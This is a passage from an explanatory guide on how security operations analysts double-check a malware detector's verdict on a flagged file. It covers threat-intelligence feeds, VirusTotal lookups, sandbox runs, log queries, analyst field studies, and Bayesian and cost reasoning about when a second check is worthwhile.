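Suppose the alert also lists an internet address that ReportSync.exe tried to contact. The analyst searches for it in the SOC's threat-intelligence platform, which collects feeds, or regularly updated lists of addresses, domains or file hashes that somebody has linked to attacks. Each entry is called an indicator. One feed has an entry for the address, dated 11 weeks ago, that labels it a "malware server" with medium confidence.

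Before relying on this match, the analyst should find out where it came from. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues studied 47 feeds of addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. Some providers watched attacks on decoy machines they had set up, while others passed on whatever their members submitted. Commercial services that combined many feeds could lose track of how the original data was collected. Two feeds may therefore list the same address because two organizations observed an attack, or because both took it from the same source.

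The label on an address also matters. "Malware server" is fairly specific, but Li and colleagues found many entries marked only "malicious" or "suspicious". Others were marked "scanner", which can mean that a machine was looking for open network ports or probing other machines for known weaknesses. Neither activity would show that a program contacting that address is malware.

An IP address can also belong to many websites at once. Li and colleagues checked the 47 feeds for addresses belonging to very popular sites, and found at least one in 21 of them. The sites included GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. Attackers sometimes keep files on services like these, but so do ordinary businesses. A domain is usually more specific than an address, so the analyst should also search for the domain if the alert includes it.

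An entry may also be out of date. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so one that served malware 11 weeks ago may belong to another customer today. Of the feeds Li and colleagues examined, one kept each entry for 90 days, another for 30, and a third kept nearly all its entries for the whole study. Some feeds give only the date of an observation, so users must decide when it expires. Li and colleagues treated such entries as valid for 30 days, while Bouwman and colleagues allowed 360 days when they compared feeds, to avoid missing any overlap.

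File hashes don't expire in this way, because a hash always refers to the same contents, but a feed can still list the wrong file. Li and colleagues found hashes of Microsoft Office programs and the Windows calculator in feeds of malicious files. They suggest that malware may sometimes inject itself into a legitimate program, which users then report as malicious.

### How much the feeds cover

A match in one feed would be easier to judge if a second feed usually confirmed it. Li and colleagues measured how often that happens. For two feeds *A* and *B*, they defined the overlap as

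|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|,

the number of indicators in both feeds divided by the number in *A*. The overlap was usually tiny. More than 97% of the addresses in the feeds about malware, botnets (networks of hijacked machines), attempts to exploit software flaws, and spam appeared in only one feed of their category. In six of the eight feeds of file hashes, more than 95% of the entries appeared in no other feed. The researchers also had data from 2016, which showed much the same pattern for addresses.

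Low overlap could mean that each feed covers its own part of the internet well, so the researchers needed an independent record of what the feeds should contain. For scanning, they used the University of California, San Diego's "network telescope" that monitors more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Anyone scanning the internet indiscriminately is likely to contact some of them. In three months, the telescope recorded about 20.7 million addresses that appeared to be scanning. Together, the scanning feeds contained less than 2% of these addresses, and only about 10% of those that had scanned more than 10,000 addresses in a day.

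Scanning is one of the easier kinds of attack to detect remotely. A network telescope does not record a malicious program sent to one payroll clerk, and Li and colleagues had no comparable benchmark for attacks like that.

Paying more for threat intelligence does not obviously give analysts more complete coverage. High-end services cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Bouwman and colleagues compared data from two leading vendors that both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. On average, the vendors' indicators for these groups overlapped by 2.5% for file hashes, 2.8% for IP addresses and 4.0% for domains.

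In a separate comparison covering five months of 2018, the two vendors had only 44 indicators in common. These were 13% of one vendor's indicators and 1.3% of the other's, whose list was about ten times as long. On average, a shared indicator appeared in one vendor's feed more than a month before the other's, although 44 cases give only a rough average. Four large open feeds, with about 188,000 indicators in total, shared three indicators with one vendor and ten with the other.

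The customers seemed less bothered by this than the researchers expected. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan, whose organizations paid for threat intelligence. Interviewees said that paid feeds were more accurate, but when the researchers pressed them, they seemed to mean that the feeds were smaller and more carefully selected. Buying such a feed makes sense because analysts waste less time on false alarms. An analyst checking a verdict may have reason to take a match seriously, but can conclude very little from the lack of one.

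One manager at a service provider valued the vendors' written reports because his analysts have to explain alerts to customers, sometimes at two in the morning and sometimes when the alert turns out to be false. The reports give the analysts something to tell the customer, a use that is closer to re-checking a verdict to gain confidence in it than to re-checking it to find errors.

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why so much goes unrecorded. It surveyed 18 SOC analysts, security researchers and engineers in five organizations about their work producing and sharing threat intelligence, so the answers don't show how analysts look things up. Seventeen of the 18 said they struggle to avoid exposing private information when they share threat intelligence. Thirteen had trouble picking out the relevant events from noisy logs. Most relied on scripts and manual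 analysis, and only three used language models.

Vasan and colleagues also cite a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analyzed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. Another company may already have investigated the address in the ReportSync.exe alert without sharing its findings. Language models might eventually reduce the work involved, but in the researchers' pilot tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 recovered only a fraction of the indicators in the evidence, and an expert still had to review their output.

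### Three results for ReportSync.exe

Suppose 48 of 70 engines flag ReportSync.exe, VirusTotal first saw it three weeks ago, and most of the labels name the same password-stealing malware. Groups of related engines can't account for this many detections, because even the loosest grouping Zhu and colleagues report contained only 28 engines. The analyst has good reason to accept the verdict and isolate the laptop. If the labels instead name a well-known remote-control program, the alert may still be a benign trigger, however many engines flag the file.

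A multi-scanner lookup is most convincing when dozens of engines recognize a file that has been circulating for three weeks, but analysts need it least then, because an ordinary signature would probably have caught the file too.

If only two engines flag the file, it is malicious by the rule that most researchers in the survey used, but benign by any rule that requires five detections. The analyst should check which engines flagged it. Detections from Emsisoft and GData may amount to a single detection, and if one of the two engines belongs to the vendor that raised the alert, only the other detection comes from outside that vendor. Generic labels would fit a harmless packed program, while the name of a specific malware family would be more worrying.

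The date VirusTotal first saw the file also matters. If it was this morning, many more detections could follow the first two. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, engines caught more of the new malware at the end of the study than on the first day. The researchers recommend submitting a file on three consecutive days to identify brief glitches. That is sensible for someone assembling a dataset, but an analyst can hardly leave a possibly infected laptop running that long. Two detections don't settle the case, so the analyst has to look for evidence elsewhere.

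In the third case, VirusTotal has no record of the hash, which means that nobody has submitted that exact file and no engine on VirusTotal has scanned it. A report in which none of the 70 engines flags the file at least shows that they scanned it, but this is weaker reassurance than it seems. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, 81% of the files that every engine passed on the first day later received at least one malicious label, although many of those labels were brief glitches.

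A contractor's tool that exists only on this company's computers would have no record, and neither would malware that an attacker compiled yesterday for this company. A missing record could help tell the two apart only if it were much more common for one than for the other. Attackers can also disguise existing malware so that it has no record. Zhu and colleagues disguised four well-known pieces of ransomware, and all 120 resulting files were new to VirusTotal. They ran each file to confirm that it still did its damage.

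VirusTotal can also lack files that somebody already considers malicious. Li and colleagues searched it for the hashes in their feeds. Only 0.02% of the hashes were missing in one feed of 39,702, but 73% were missing in a small feed of 298 and 99% in another of 267. They suggest that small feeds may concentrate on particular malicious files that are not widely known. Nobody confirmed that every hash in those feeds belonged to malware, so the percentages don't measure how much malware VirusTotal misses.

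A learned detector should also be most useful on these files. Someone usually has to find and analyze an example of malware before a signature can detect it, whereas a model can flag a new file because it resembles known malware. If analysts close alerts on these files because VirusTotal has no record of them, they will discard some of the detections that justified buying the model.

The analyst could upload ReportSync.exe and get first-day verdicts from 70 scanners, but that could expose the contractor's code or alert an attacker. A SOC that pays for threat intelligence could ask the vendor's own analysts, though the contracts described to Bouwman and colleagues typically allowed only about ten such requests a year. Otherwise the analyst has to find out what the file does when it runs, or what it has already done on the laptop.

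## Sandbox detonation and log queries

A model can score ReportSync.exe from its contents without anyone running it. A sandbox run or a search of the company's logs can show what the program does, so either can give the analyst evidence the model did not use.

### Running ReportSync.exe in isolation

The analyst submits a copy of the file to the sandbox, which opens it in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) and records what the file does for a few minutes. The sandbox then produces a report and resets the virtual machine so that the file's changes don't affect the next run.

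Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 professional malware analysts from 18 companies about how they set up sandboxes (*An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, 2021). Most were specialists who study files in depth, so their answers show what careful sandboxing involves rather than what a junior analyst does during a shift.

All the participants used virtual machines, partly because physical ones cost more and can't keep up with large numbers of files. The analyst also has to choose the machine's operating system, programs, language, time zone and sample files. These choices matter because a malicious Word document, for example, may do nothing on a machine without Microsoft Office. Ten participants described using one general-purpose setup for many files, and five adapted the setup to particular files. One ran malware on an operating system similar to his customers'.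 For ReportSync.exe, a good imitation of the payroll laptop would include the accounting software and a few dummy spreadsheets.

Malware often contacts a server for instructions or more files, so 17 of the 21 participants saw benefits in giving it a real internet connection. They took precautions, such as blocking types of traffic that attackers use to overwhelm other people's websites. Two participants, from incident response and threat-intelligence teams, worried that attackers could trace the connection back to their company. To avoid this, an analyst can have the sandbox send imitation replies, but malware that expects a particular file from its server may not continue without it.

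Fifteen participants ran files for less than five minutes because they had limited machines and many files. Commercial sandboxes also tend to run files briefly. For *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues wrote a harmless program that contacted their own server every ten seconds, then submitted it to VirusTotal and several online sandboxes. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it, most of them once and for between 30 seconds and four minutes. Malware could contact an attacker's server in the same way, so submitting ReportSync.exe to a public sandbox can reveal the investigation, much as uploading it to VirusTotal can.

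### Reading the report

Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSOCEval*, a set of tests for language models, give a short invented report on a program called invoice_scanner.exe. Its process tree, which shows which program started which, looks like this:

explorer.exe → cmd.exe → invoice_scanner.exe → rundll32.exe → svchost.exe

The first program is the Windows desktop and the second is a command prompt. The last two are standard parts of Windows that malware can use to run its own code. A program that scans invoices has little obvious reason to start them, so an analyst would want to know why it did.

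The report also lists two network connections and files that the program created or wrote to. Codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, indicate that the program changed the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, and inserted code into another process. A registry change can be harmless but can also make a program start every time the user logs in.

One line in the invented report reads "Drops malicious DLL", meaning that the program saved a harmful code library to disk. A sandbox can directly record that a library was saved, but "malicious" is a judgment. Many real reports contain such judgments, and some also give the file an overall malware score. An analyst who looks only at the score replaces one tool's verdict with another's. The recorded actions are more useful for re-checking the verdict because the analyst can compare them with what ReportSync.exe is supposed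 to do.

That comparison requires some knowledge of normal behavior. A participant in the study by Yong Wong and colleagues warned that ordinary Windows and Adobe activity turns up in sandbox results and "can trick people a lot." Among programs that finished within a minute, Küchler and colleagues found signs of network activity in 51% of the malicious ones and 67% of the benign ones, probably because many of the benign programs were installers. ReportSync.exe's contact with a server is therefore not evidence against it unless the analyst also knows something about the server or what the program sent.

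Real reports are also much longer than the invented one. Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues (2026), in *From Sandbox to Enforcement*, describe the output of CAPEv2, an open-source sandbox, as detailed but unranked, with no statement of how much confidence each item deserves. Their own system sorts the items into three levels:

- "Corroborated" items also appear in at least one source other than the sandbox.
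- "Attested" items come only from the sandbox, but they describe behavior or something that the sandbox witnessed directly.
- "Observed" items are isolated details from the sandbox alone, such as an address that the file merely contacted.

Only corroborated items can trigger automatic blocking, because malware may evade a single sensor. Analysts review the attested items and treat the observed ones as background.

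Corroboration can be weaker evidence than it sounds. Kekatos and colleagues point out that if researchers take their test files from the malware collection MalwareBazaar, looking up the files' hashes there will almost by definition produce a match. Their system also uses a language model to summarize the evidence, and it discards any statement that cites evidence that doesn't exist. This happened about 12% of the time when they ran the system at scale. If a summary hasn't been checked this way, an analyst should review the recorded actions before relying on it.

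### How much a short run reveals

To test whether a few minutes is long enough to learn much about a program, Küchler and colleagues ran about 100,000 Windows files for up to 15 minutes each. They collected the files from VirusTotal between November 2019 and May 2020. About 86,000 were malicious, and the researchers ran those on the day VirusTotal first received them.

The researchers tracked basic blocks, which are short stretches of program code that run from beginning to end without branching. If *B*(*t*) is the number of different blocks that have run by minute *t*, then

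relative coverage = *B*(*t*) / *B*(15)

absolute coverage = *B*(*t*) / *N*,

where *N* is the estimated number of blocks in the whole program. Relative coverage measures how much of a 15-minute run the analyst would get by stopping at minute *t*. Absolute coverage measures how much of the program has run at all.

Two-minute runs reached about 98% relative coverage, meaning they recorded nearly everything that a 15-minute run would have. Absolute coverage, the share of the program's whole code that ran, was usually between 10% and 40% and averaged about 22%, so most of the code never ran even in 15 minutes. Low absolute coverage isn't suspicious in itself, since ordinary programs contain code for errors, rarely used options and situations that don't arise. The benign files averaged only 24%.

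Many programs stayed active for much longer than two minutes, but mostly repeated themselves. Ransomware that encrypts a thousand documents, for example, makes thousands of requests to the operating system, all from the same few pieces of code. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish malicious from benign files by the requests they make. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.968 using the first minute of activity and 0.966 using the first ten minutes.

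The researchers recommend running a program for two minutes for most purposes, adjusted for the speed of the sandbox. Their sandbox slowed programs by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7, so a faster one might reach the same point sooner. They ran the programs on a 32-bit version of Windows 7, which was already old at the time. They also excluded about a tenth of the files for showing too little activity, so the 98% figure applies only to programs that ran properly.

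Network addresses are an exception. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rossow and colleagues, who ran malware for up to an hour and saw only 23.6% of the contacted endpoints in the first five minutes. A short run may therefore miss most of the addresses an analyst wants to search for in the company's logs.

In *The rhythm of execution*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated that the chance of a sandbox producing further intelligence if it keeps running is 9.2% after three minutes and 7.4% after five. That is a good reason to stop early for a company that processes hundreds of thousands of files a day, but an analyst with one suspicious file and a payroll laptop at risk might reasonably let the sandbox run for an hour.

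### What a clean run can mean

Suppose the sandbox report shows that ReportSync.exe opened a window, created an empty spreadsheet and closed. Four explanations would fit this report, and the obvious one is that the program is a harmless export tool.

The sandbox may have lacked something the file needs. Küchler and colleagues describe Blackmoon, a family of banking malware that tries to insert its code into particular programs. None of them was running in their sandbox, so the malware exited. ReportSync.exe might do the same on a machine without the accounting software. Other files need specific options when they start, or another component that the analyst didn't submit. A participant in Yong Wong and colleagues' study explained that the second stage of an attack often won't run unless the first stage downloads and loads it. Even a well-prepared sandbox can miss the harmful part if the attacker's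 server has gone offline.

The run may also have been too short, because some malware waits before doing anything harmful. In tests by Küchler and colleagues, 14% of the malicious files used one of Windows' standard functions for pausing a program, but only 3.1% paused for more than three minutes in total. A sandbox can skip these pauses, but only four of the 32 that ran the researchers' harmless test program did. They estimate that a sandbox that doesn't skip the pauses will miss the behavior of 2% to 3% of malware because of them. Malware can also wait in other ways, so the full figure is probably higher.

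Finally, the malware may have detected the sandbox. Some malicious programs check for signs that they're running on an analysis machine, then exit or do something innocuous. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2014 study by the security company Symantec in which 18% of samples would not run on a virtual machine. That figure is too old to apply to current malware, but evasion is still a problem. Sixteen of the 21 analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed used techniques to expose the behavior of evasive malware.

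Before interpreting a clean report, the analyst should check that the program ran. If the process ended after a second with an error message, the test failed and the file is no more likely to be safe than before. Küchler and colleagues excluded about a tenth of the malicious files and about a tenth of the benign ones for inactivity, so a run in which almost nothing happens is poor evidence either way.

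If the program did run, an analyst can change the conditions and try again. A participant in the study by Yong Wong and colleagues described moving from a virtual machine to a physical one, then studying the code by hand if the file still did nothing. Most junior analysts can't reverse-engineer a program, but they can usually search the company's logs.

### Following a connection through the logs

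Suppose a longer sandbox run shows ReportSync.exe contacting 203.0.113.25, an invented address. To find out whether the same thing happened at the company, the analyst searches the SIEM in four steps, using the results of each search in the next.

1. **Which internal machine contacted the address?** The firewall's log shows one connection, from 10.20.4.17 at 9:52 a.m. If half the finance department had contacted the address every month for a year, it would probably belong to a service that the company uses.
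2. **Which device held 10.20.4.17 at that time?** Office networks usually lend addresses to devices temporarily, and a separate log records each loan. At 9:52 the address belonged to ACCT-LAPTOP-07, the laptop in the alert. By the afternoon it could belong to somebody's phone.
3. **Which process made the connection?** The endpoint agent's log shows that it was ReportSync.exe, which the payroll clerk had started from the desktop.
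4. **What happened before and after?** At 9:47 the browser had saved the file from the contractor's website. After the clerk opened it, the program read three payroll spreadsheets and sent about two megabytes of data to the address. It didn't change any startup settings.

The query for the third step might look like this:

```sql
SELECT time, process_name, process_hash, parent_process, user_name
FROM   connection_log
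WHERE  host_name = 'ACCT-LAPTOP-07'
  AND  remote_address = '203.0.113.25'
  AND  time BETWEEN '2026-10-06 09:47' AND '2026-10-06 09:57'
ORDER BY time
```

The first line lists the details the analyst wants, and the second names the log that contains them. The conditions limit the search to one laptop, one address and ten minutes. SIEM products use different query languages and field names, but most can run an equivalent search. The analyst retrieves the file's hash as well as its name because anyone can name a program ReportSync.exe. A matching hash confirms that this is the file the model scored.

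The fourth step is the most informative and the hardest to reduce to a single query, because the analyst has to read through a period of activity on the laptop and decide which events belong together. In this case, the logs help by shifting the analyst's attention from the file to payroll data, but either an export tool or a program that steals data could have left these records.

### How the chain breaks

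An error in one step affects all the later ones. If the analyst identifies the wrong laptop in the second step, the third query will search that machine and find no connection, and ReportSync.exe will appear harmless.

Some records may never have existed. In many companies, web traffic passes through a proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of everyone's computers. The firewall then records the proxy's address, so the analyst needs the proxy's log to find the laptop. A laptop may also have no endpoint agent, or the agent may have stopped working. eSecurity Planet's *When Malware Does Math* advises defenders to watch for devices that stop sending logs and for systems whose security tools have been turned off or changed, either of which may be the work of an attacker.

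An empty result looks the same whether the laptop made no connection or sent no records. The analyst can tell which happened by searching for activity of any kind from ACCT-LAPTOP-07 during the same ten minutes. If there is none even though the clerk was using the laptop, the log has a gap.

Other records may have expired, because companies delete logs after a set period to save storage. That period can differ from one log to another. Suppose a company keeps firewall records for 90 days but records of address assignments for only 30. An analyst investigating a connection from 11 weeks ago could find that 10.20.4.17 made it but would have no record of which device held that address at the time. The device that holds it now is very likely a different one.

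Clock errors cause failures that are harder to notice. If the laptop's clock is seven minutes slow, its log will show the 9:52 connection at 9:45, just outside the window in the sample query. A time zone mistake can shift an event by several hours. Clock differences can also reverse the apparent order of events on two machines, so that a program seems to contact a server before anyone has downloaded it. Widening the window helps, and comparing the recorded times of an event that appears in both logs can show how far apart the clocks are.

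Finally, the query may be too narrow. ReportSync.exe might contact a domain whose address changes every few hours, so the laptop could have used a different address from the one in the sandbox report. Searching for the domain instead of the address would find the connection. Searching for the hash would also find a renamed copy of the file, which a filename search would miss.

### How junior analysts investigate alerts

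Real investigations are less orderly than the four steps above. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes tier 1 analysts as relying mainly on unwritten knowledge and working very differently from one another. It proposes a fixed order for collecting four kinds of information. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of analysts working without that structure.

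The researchers worked with a commercial SOC that monitors a European university and a number of smaller organizations. Five analysts investigated 80 alerts each in the SOC's own SIEM, explaining their reasoning aloud while the researchers recorded the screen and the conversation. Each alert went to two analysts, so the 400 investigations covered 200 alerts. Real attacks are rare, so the researchers replayed recorded attack traffic into the SOC's sensors, which produced 22 alerts that called for escalation. The other 178 came from the SOC's normal work and included false alarms, harmless scans and failed attacks.

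The table shows how often the analysts obtained each kind of information, in the order that the 2023 study recommends.

| Information | Example for ReportSync.exe | Investigations of successful attacks (44) | Other investigations (356) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the alert is relevant | What condition triggered the alert, and whether this laptop is one the SOC monitors | 80% | 49% |
| Related alerts | Other alerts from the laptop that morning | 50% | 48% |
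| Context | What the laptop was doing | 98% | 97% |
| Evidence of an attack | Whether 203.0.113.25 is malicious and whether an attack succeeded | 89% | 54% |

The analysts almost always looked at what the machine had been doing, usually in the SIEM. In 160 of the 400 investigations, they looked for evidence of an attack with external tools such as VirusTotal or URLscan, which examines websites. They did this in 80% of the investigations of successful attacks and 35% of the rest.

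This is the most direct evidence so far of how often analysts consult outside sources before deciding, because the researchers observed it instead of relying on descriptions of the analysts' habits. But the alerts came from written rules, not machine-learning models. The analysts were also interns from the same university program with about three months' experience, and they knew a researcher was listening. The percentages may be quite different for experienced analysts looking at a model's score.

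The two groups of alerts differ partly because analysts stopped investigating an alert as soon as they had a reason to dismiss it. In 24 investigations, that reason was a "404" response, which means that the page a computer requested did not exist. If the computer received nothing from a suspicious website, the analyst had little reason to find out whether the website was malicious. One analyst started investigating a simple scan alert by checking whether the target had responded, hoping to close the alert quickly.

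Analysts also relied on memory. In 22% of investigations, they recalled related alerts, such as an attempt to guess passwords that "happens quite often." Kersten and colleagues found only one case in which an analyst searched the SIEM for how often an alert had fired. Memory is faster than a query, but an analyst who relies on it could easily dismiss an attack that resembles an earlier false alarm.

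The median investigation involved four actions, and investigations of successful attacks involved eight. Some analysts worked in a fairly consistent order, while others moved back and forth. One analyst opened a log, checked an address in it, realized it was the wrong log and looked for another. This happened eight times in a single investigation. The sample query would not have helped, because its second line has to name the right log.

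Following a set order seems to help analysts investigate alerts. In the experiment in *'Give Me Structure'*, ten tier 1 analysts had 167% higher odds of classifying an alert correctly when they followed the recommended order, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 73%. Kersten and colleagues later built the same structure into the SOC's SIEM, with prepared queries for some of the information. In a test with four analysts and 36 investigations, those using the tool collected more relevant information about attacks in fewer actions. Both experiments were small and used network alerts, so they don't show how much the approach would help with a flagged file.

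### What the file can do and what it did

A sandbox shows what ReportSync.exe can do on a machine the analyst has prepared, while logs show what happened on this laptop. If the endpoint agent blocked the file before anyone opened it, the logs contain nothing about its behavior, so the analyst needs a sandbox to learn what it would have done. Logs can reveal more than a sandbox about malware like Blackmoon, which did nothing in the researchers' sandbox. On a customer's computer with the right program running, the endpoint log might show it inserting its code.

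Analysts can also use the results of each check to improve the other. Logs can show which options the clerk's computer used to start ReportSync.exe, and the analyst can repeat the sandbox run with those options. That run may reveal a new address or filename to search for in the logs. Agreement between the two checks is more useful than a second antivirus detection in at least one respect, because the analyst can see what the program did without trusting another classification. It still doesn't show whether the company wanted the program to do it.

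The sandbox and the logs recorded ReportSync.exe sending payroll data to an outside server. This is normal work if the accounts manager hired the contractor to build a tool for that purpose, but theft if nobody agreed to it. The technical evidence could be identical in both cases.

The same difficulty arises if ReportSync.exe is a remote-control program. The logs may show that an IT administrator's account installed it at 9:30, but an intruder who had stolen the administrator's password would leave the same entry. If there is no work order, the analyst has to ask the administrator whether they installed it, preferably by phone, since the intruder may be reading the administrator's email.

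## How much a second check can change the probability that a verdict is right

Lookups, sandbox runs and log searches can all be misleading, so an analyst has to decide how much each result should change their confidence in the verdict. Probability theory provides a rule for this, but few SOCs have all the numbers required to apply it.

Suppose a company's endpoint agents scan 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.2% of the benign ones. It raises 95 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so 32% of the flagged files are malicious. ReportSync.exe is one of these 295 files.

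The detector is wrong about most of its alarms because benign files outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one benign record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that everyone would then ignore them. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) argues that the problem persists.

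### Updating the odds

The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds that a flagged file is malicious are 95 to 200, or about 0.475. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a check:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a result occurs with true alarms than with false ones. If *s* is the share of true alarms that the check also flags, and *f* is the share of false alarms that it also flags, then

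likelihood ratio of a second flag = *s* / *f*

likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose the analyst's check flags 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. A second flag has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the odds from 0.475 to about 4.3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 81%. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of one-ninth and lowers the probability to 5%.

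Counting the files gives the same answer. The check flags 85 or 86 of the real infections and about 20 of the false alarms. It returns a clean result for the other 180 or so false alarms, which saves a lot of work, but also for the other 9 or 10 infections. An analyst who closes every alert that gets a clean result will dismiss those infections.

The same check can justify very different conclusions when malware is rarer or more common.

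| Malicious files among 100,000 | Probability that a flagged file is malicious | After a second flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 32% | 81% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 98% | 35% |

An analyst can also lower the starting odds if ReportSync.exe came from a known contractor's website, or raise them if an obscured PowerShell command wrote it to disk. But the analyst shouldn't then count the same evidence again as the result of a log query.

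### How shared errors weaken a second flag

The value of *f* can be much higher than a scanner's ordinary false-positive rate, because *f* covers only benign files that the model has already wrongly flagged. A scanner might wrongly flag 1% of all benign files but half of the benign files in the analyst's queue. Statisticians call this conditional dependence. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests depend on each other, the second test's accuracy varies with the first test's result.

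If shared errors make the check flag 50% of the false alarms instead of 10%, a second flag raises the probability that the verdict is right from 32% to only 46%. About 100 benign files now have two flags, so an analyst who acts on a second flag will be wrong more often than right. The check still catches 90% of the true alarms, so an analyst who looked only at that figure would not notice the problem.

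The overlap may be worse for packed programs like the contractor's export tool, because some engines in the tests by Zhu and colleagues flagged most of the harmless packed programs they scanned. If *f* were 70% and *s* were still 90%, a second flag would raise the probability to only 38%.

Shared errors also make it risky to multiply likelihood ratios. If five independent scanners, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, flagged ReportSync.exe, the probability that it was malicious would exceed 99.99%. If all five used the same engine, the probability would be 81%, the same as with one scanner. For this reason, *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool for labeling malware families, counts matching labels from related antivirus products as one vote.

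*Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, which concerns medical screening, recommends following a positive result with a different test, because repeating the same one may not provide an independent observation. The second test also has to be able to detect the problem. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on add-ons called "skills". Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry judged malicious, while the scanner SkillSpector raised advisories for 6.8%. SkillSpector raised advisories much more often for skills that the registry judged only suspicious.

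A scanner may be independent of the model and still be of little use for checking a malware verdict. If the scanner confirms only 7% of true alarms, a clean result lowers the probability that the file is malicious only from 32% to about 31%, at best, even if the scanner never flags a benign file.

### When to obey the result

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged file is malicious, *c* the cost of the check, *R* the cost of a needless response, and *D* the extra harm from closing the alert on a real attack instead of responding to it.

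If the analyst acts on every verdict, the average avoidable cost per flagged file is

(1 − *p*)*R*,

because the response is needless whenever the file is benign. If the analyst always runs the check and obeys it, the average cost is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*fR* + *p*(1 − *s*)*D*.

The analyst pays for every check, still responds needlessly when the check flags a benign file, and dismisses an attack when the check clears a malicious one. Checking and obeying is cheaper when the second total is less than the first, which means that

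*c* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*R* − *p*(1 − *s*)*D*.

The first term on the right is the saving from needless responses that the check prevents, and the second is the loss from real attacks that it wrongly clears.

Suppose the check takes 10 minutes and a needless response takes 60, including the time the payroll clerk spends without a laptop. With the original values (32% of flagged files are real infections, and the check flags 90% of those and 10% of false alarms), the check prevents an average of about 37 minutes of needless response per flagged file, for a net saving of 27 minutes. But it also clears a real infection in about 3.2% of cases, so it saves time overall only if a dismissed attack causes less than about 14 hours of work. If the check shares enough errors with the model to flag half of the false alarms, that limit drops to a little over five hours.

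Fourteen hours is a low limit. Rebuilding a few laptops could take that long, and recovering from ransomware across an accounts department could take far longer. Speeding up the check wouldn't help much, since even an instant lookup would raise the limit only to about 19 hours. Raising *s* from 90% to 99% would help much more, because the 10-minute check would then be worth doing as long as a dismissed attack took less than about 138 hours to recover from.

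Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient at once or order a test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, use an equivalent cost condition and credit Pauker and Kassirer with deriving two thresholds from it in 1980. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test because the result can change the treatment. This middle range is narrower when the test is more expensive or harmful. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied expected costs to security, using them to evaluate detectors singly and in pairs.

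If a dismissed attack takes 40 hours to deal with, running the 10-minute check and following its result is worthwhile when *p* is between about 0.7% and 15%. At 32%, the analyst would do better to isolate the laptop immediately, because acting on every verdict would take an average of 41 minutes per flagged file, compared with 91 minutes for running the check and following its result.

That may seem too hasty to an analyst reluctant to disrupt a colleague's work over a verdict that is probably wrong. Doctors also seem to want more certainty than these calculations require. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes two surveys in which healthcare professionals chose the probability of tuberculosis at which they would start treatment. Their intuitive answers averaged about 53% in one survey and 25% in the other, while calculations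 from the costs and benefits gave figures between 2% and 12%. This may be because doctors feel worse about harm from an unnecessary treatment than about harm from a disease they left untreated. Analysts may feel the same way about needless responses, though the surveys can't establish that.

### What to do after a clean result

The analysis so far assumes that the analyst closes the alert after a clean result, but they could also respond anyway or run another check. The first 10 minutes are already spent by then, so the choice should depend only on the time each option could still lose. If there is a 5% chance that the file is malicious, closing the alert loses less time on average than responding only if a dismissed attack would lose less than about 19 hours.

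Suppose the first check is a VirusTotal lookup and the second is an equally accurate log query that shares no errors with it. The analyst runs the log query only if the lookup comes back clean, and responds if either check flags the file. Böttcher and Felder call this an OR combination.

The log query would examine about 190 files and catch 8 or 9 of the infections that the lookup missed, but it would also wrongly flag about 18 benign files. The analyst would close the other 163 or so alerts, about one of which would be a real infection. The extra checking would take nearly 32 hours. Using both checks would be better than acting on every verdict as long as a dismissed attack did less harm than the loss of about 85 hours of work. For the lookup alone, the limit would be 14 hours.

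This improvement depends on the log query catching infections that the lookup missed. A second scanner would add much less if the file were new to it too. A log query that returned nothing would also add much less if the laptop had stopped sending records. Böttcher and Felder also assume that the tests are independent once the patient's true condition is known, and they warn that real results may be correlated.

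If an analyst re-checks a flagged file and acts only when the second check also flags it, there will be fewer needless responses but more dismissed attacks. An analyst who keeps checking until something comes back clean, then closes the alert, is following the same rule, even if unintentionally.

### Reviewing every alert in a 2026 model

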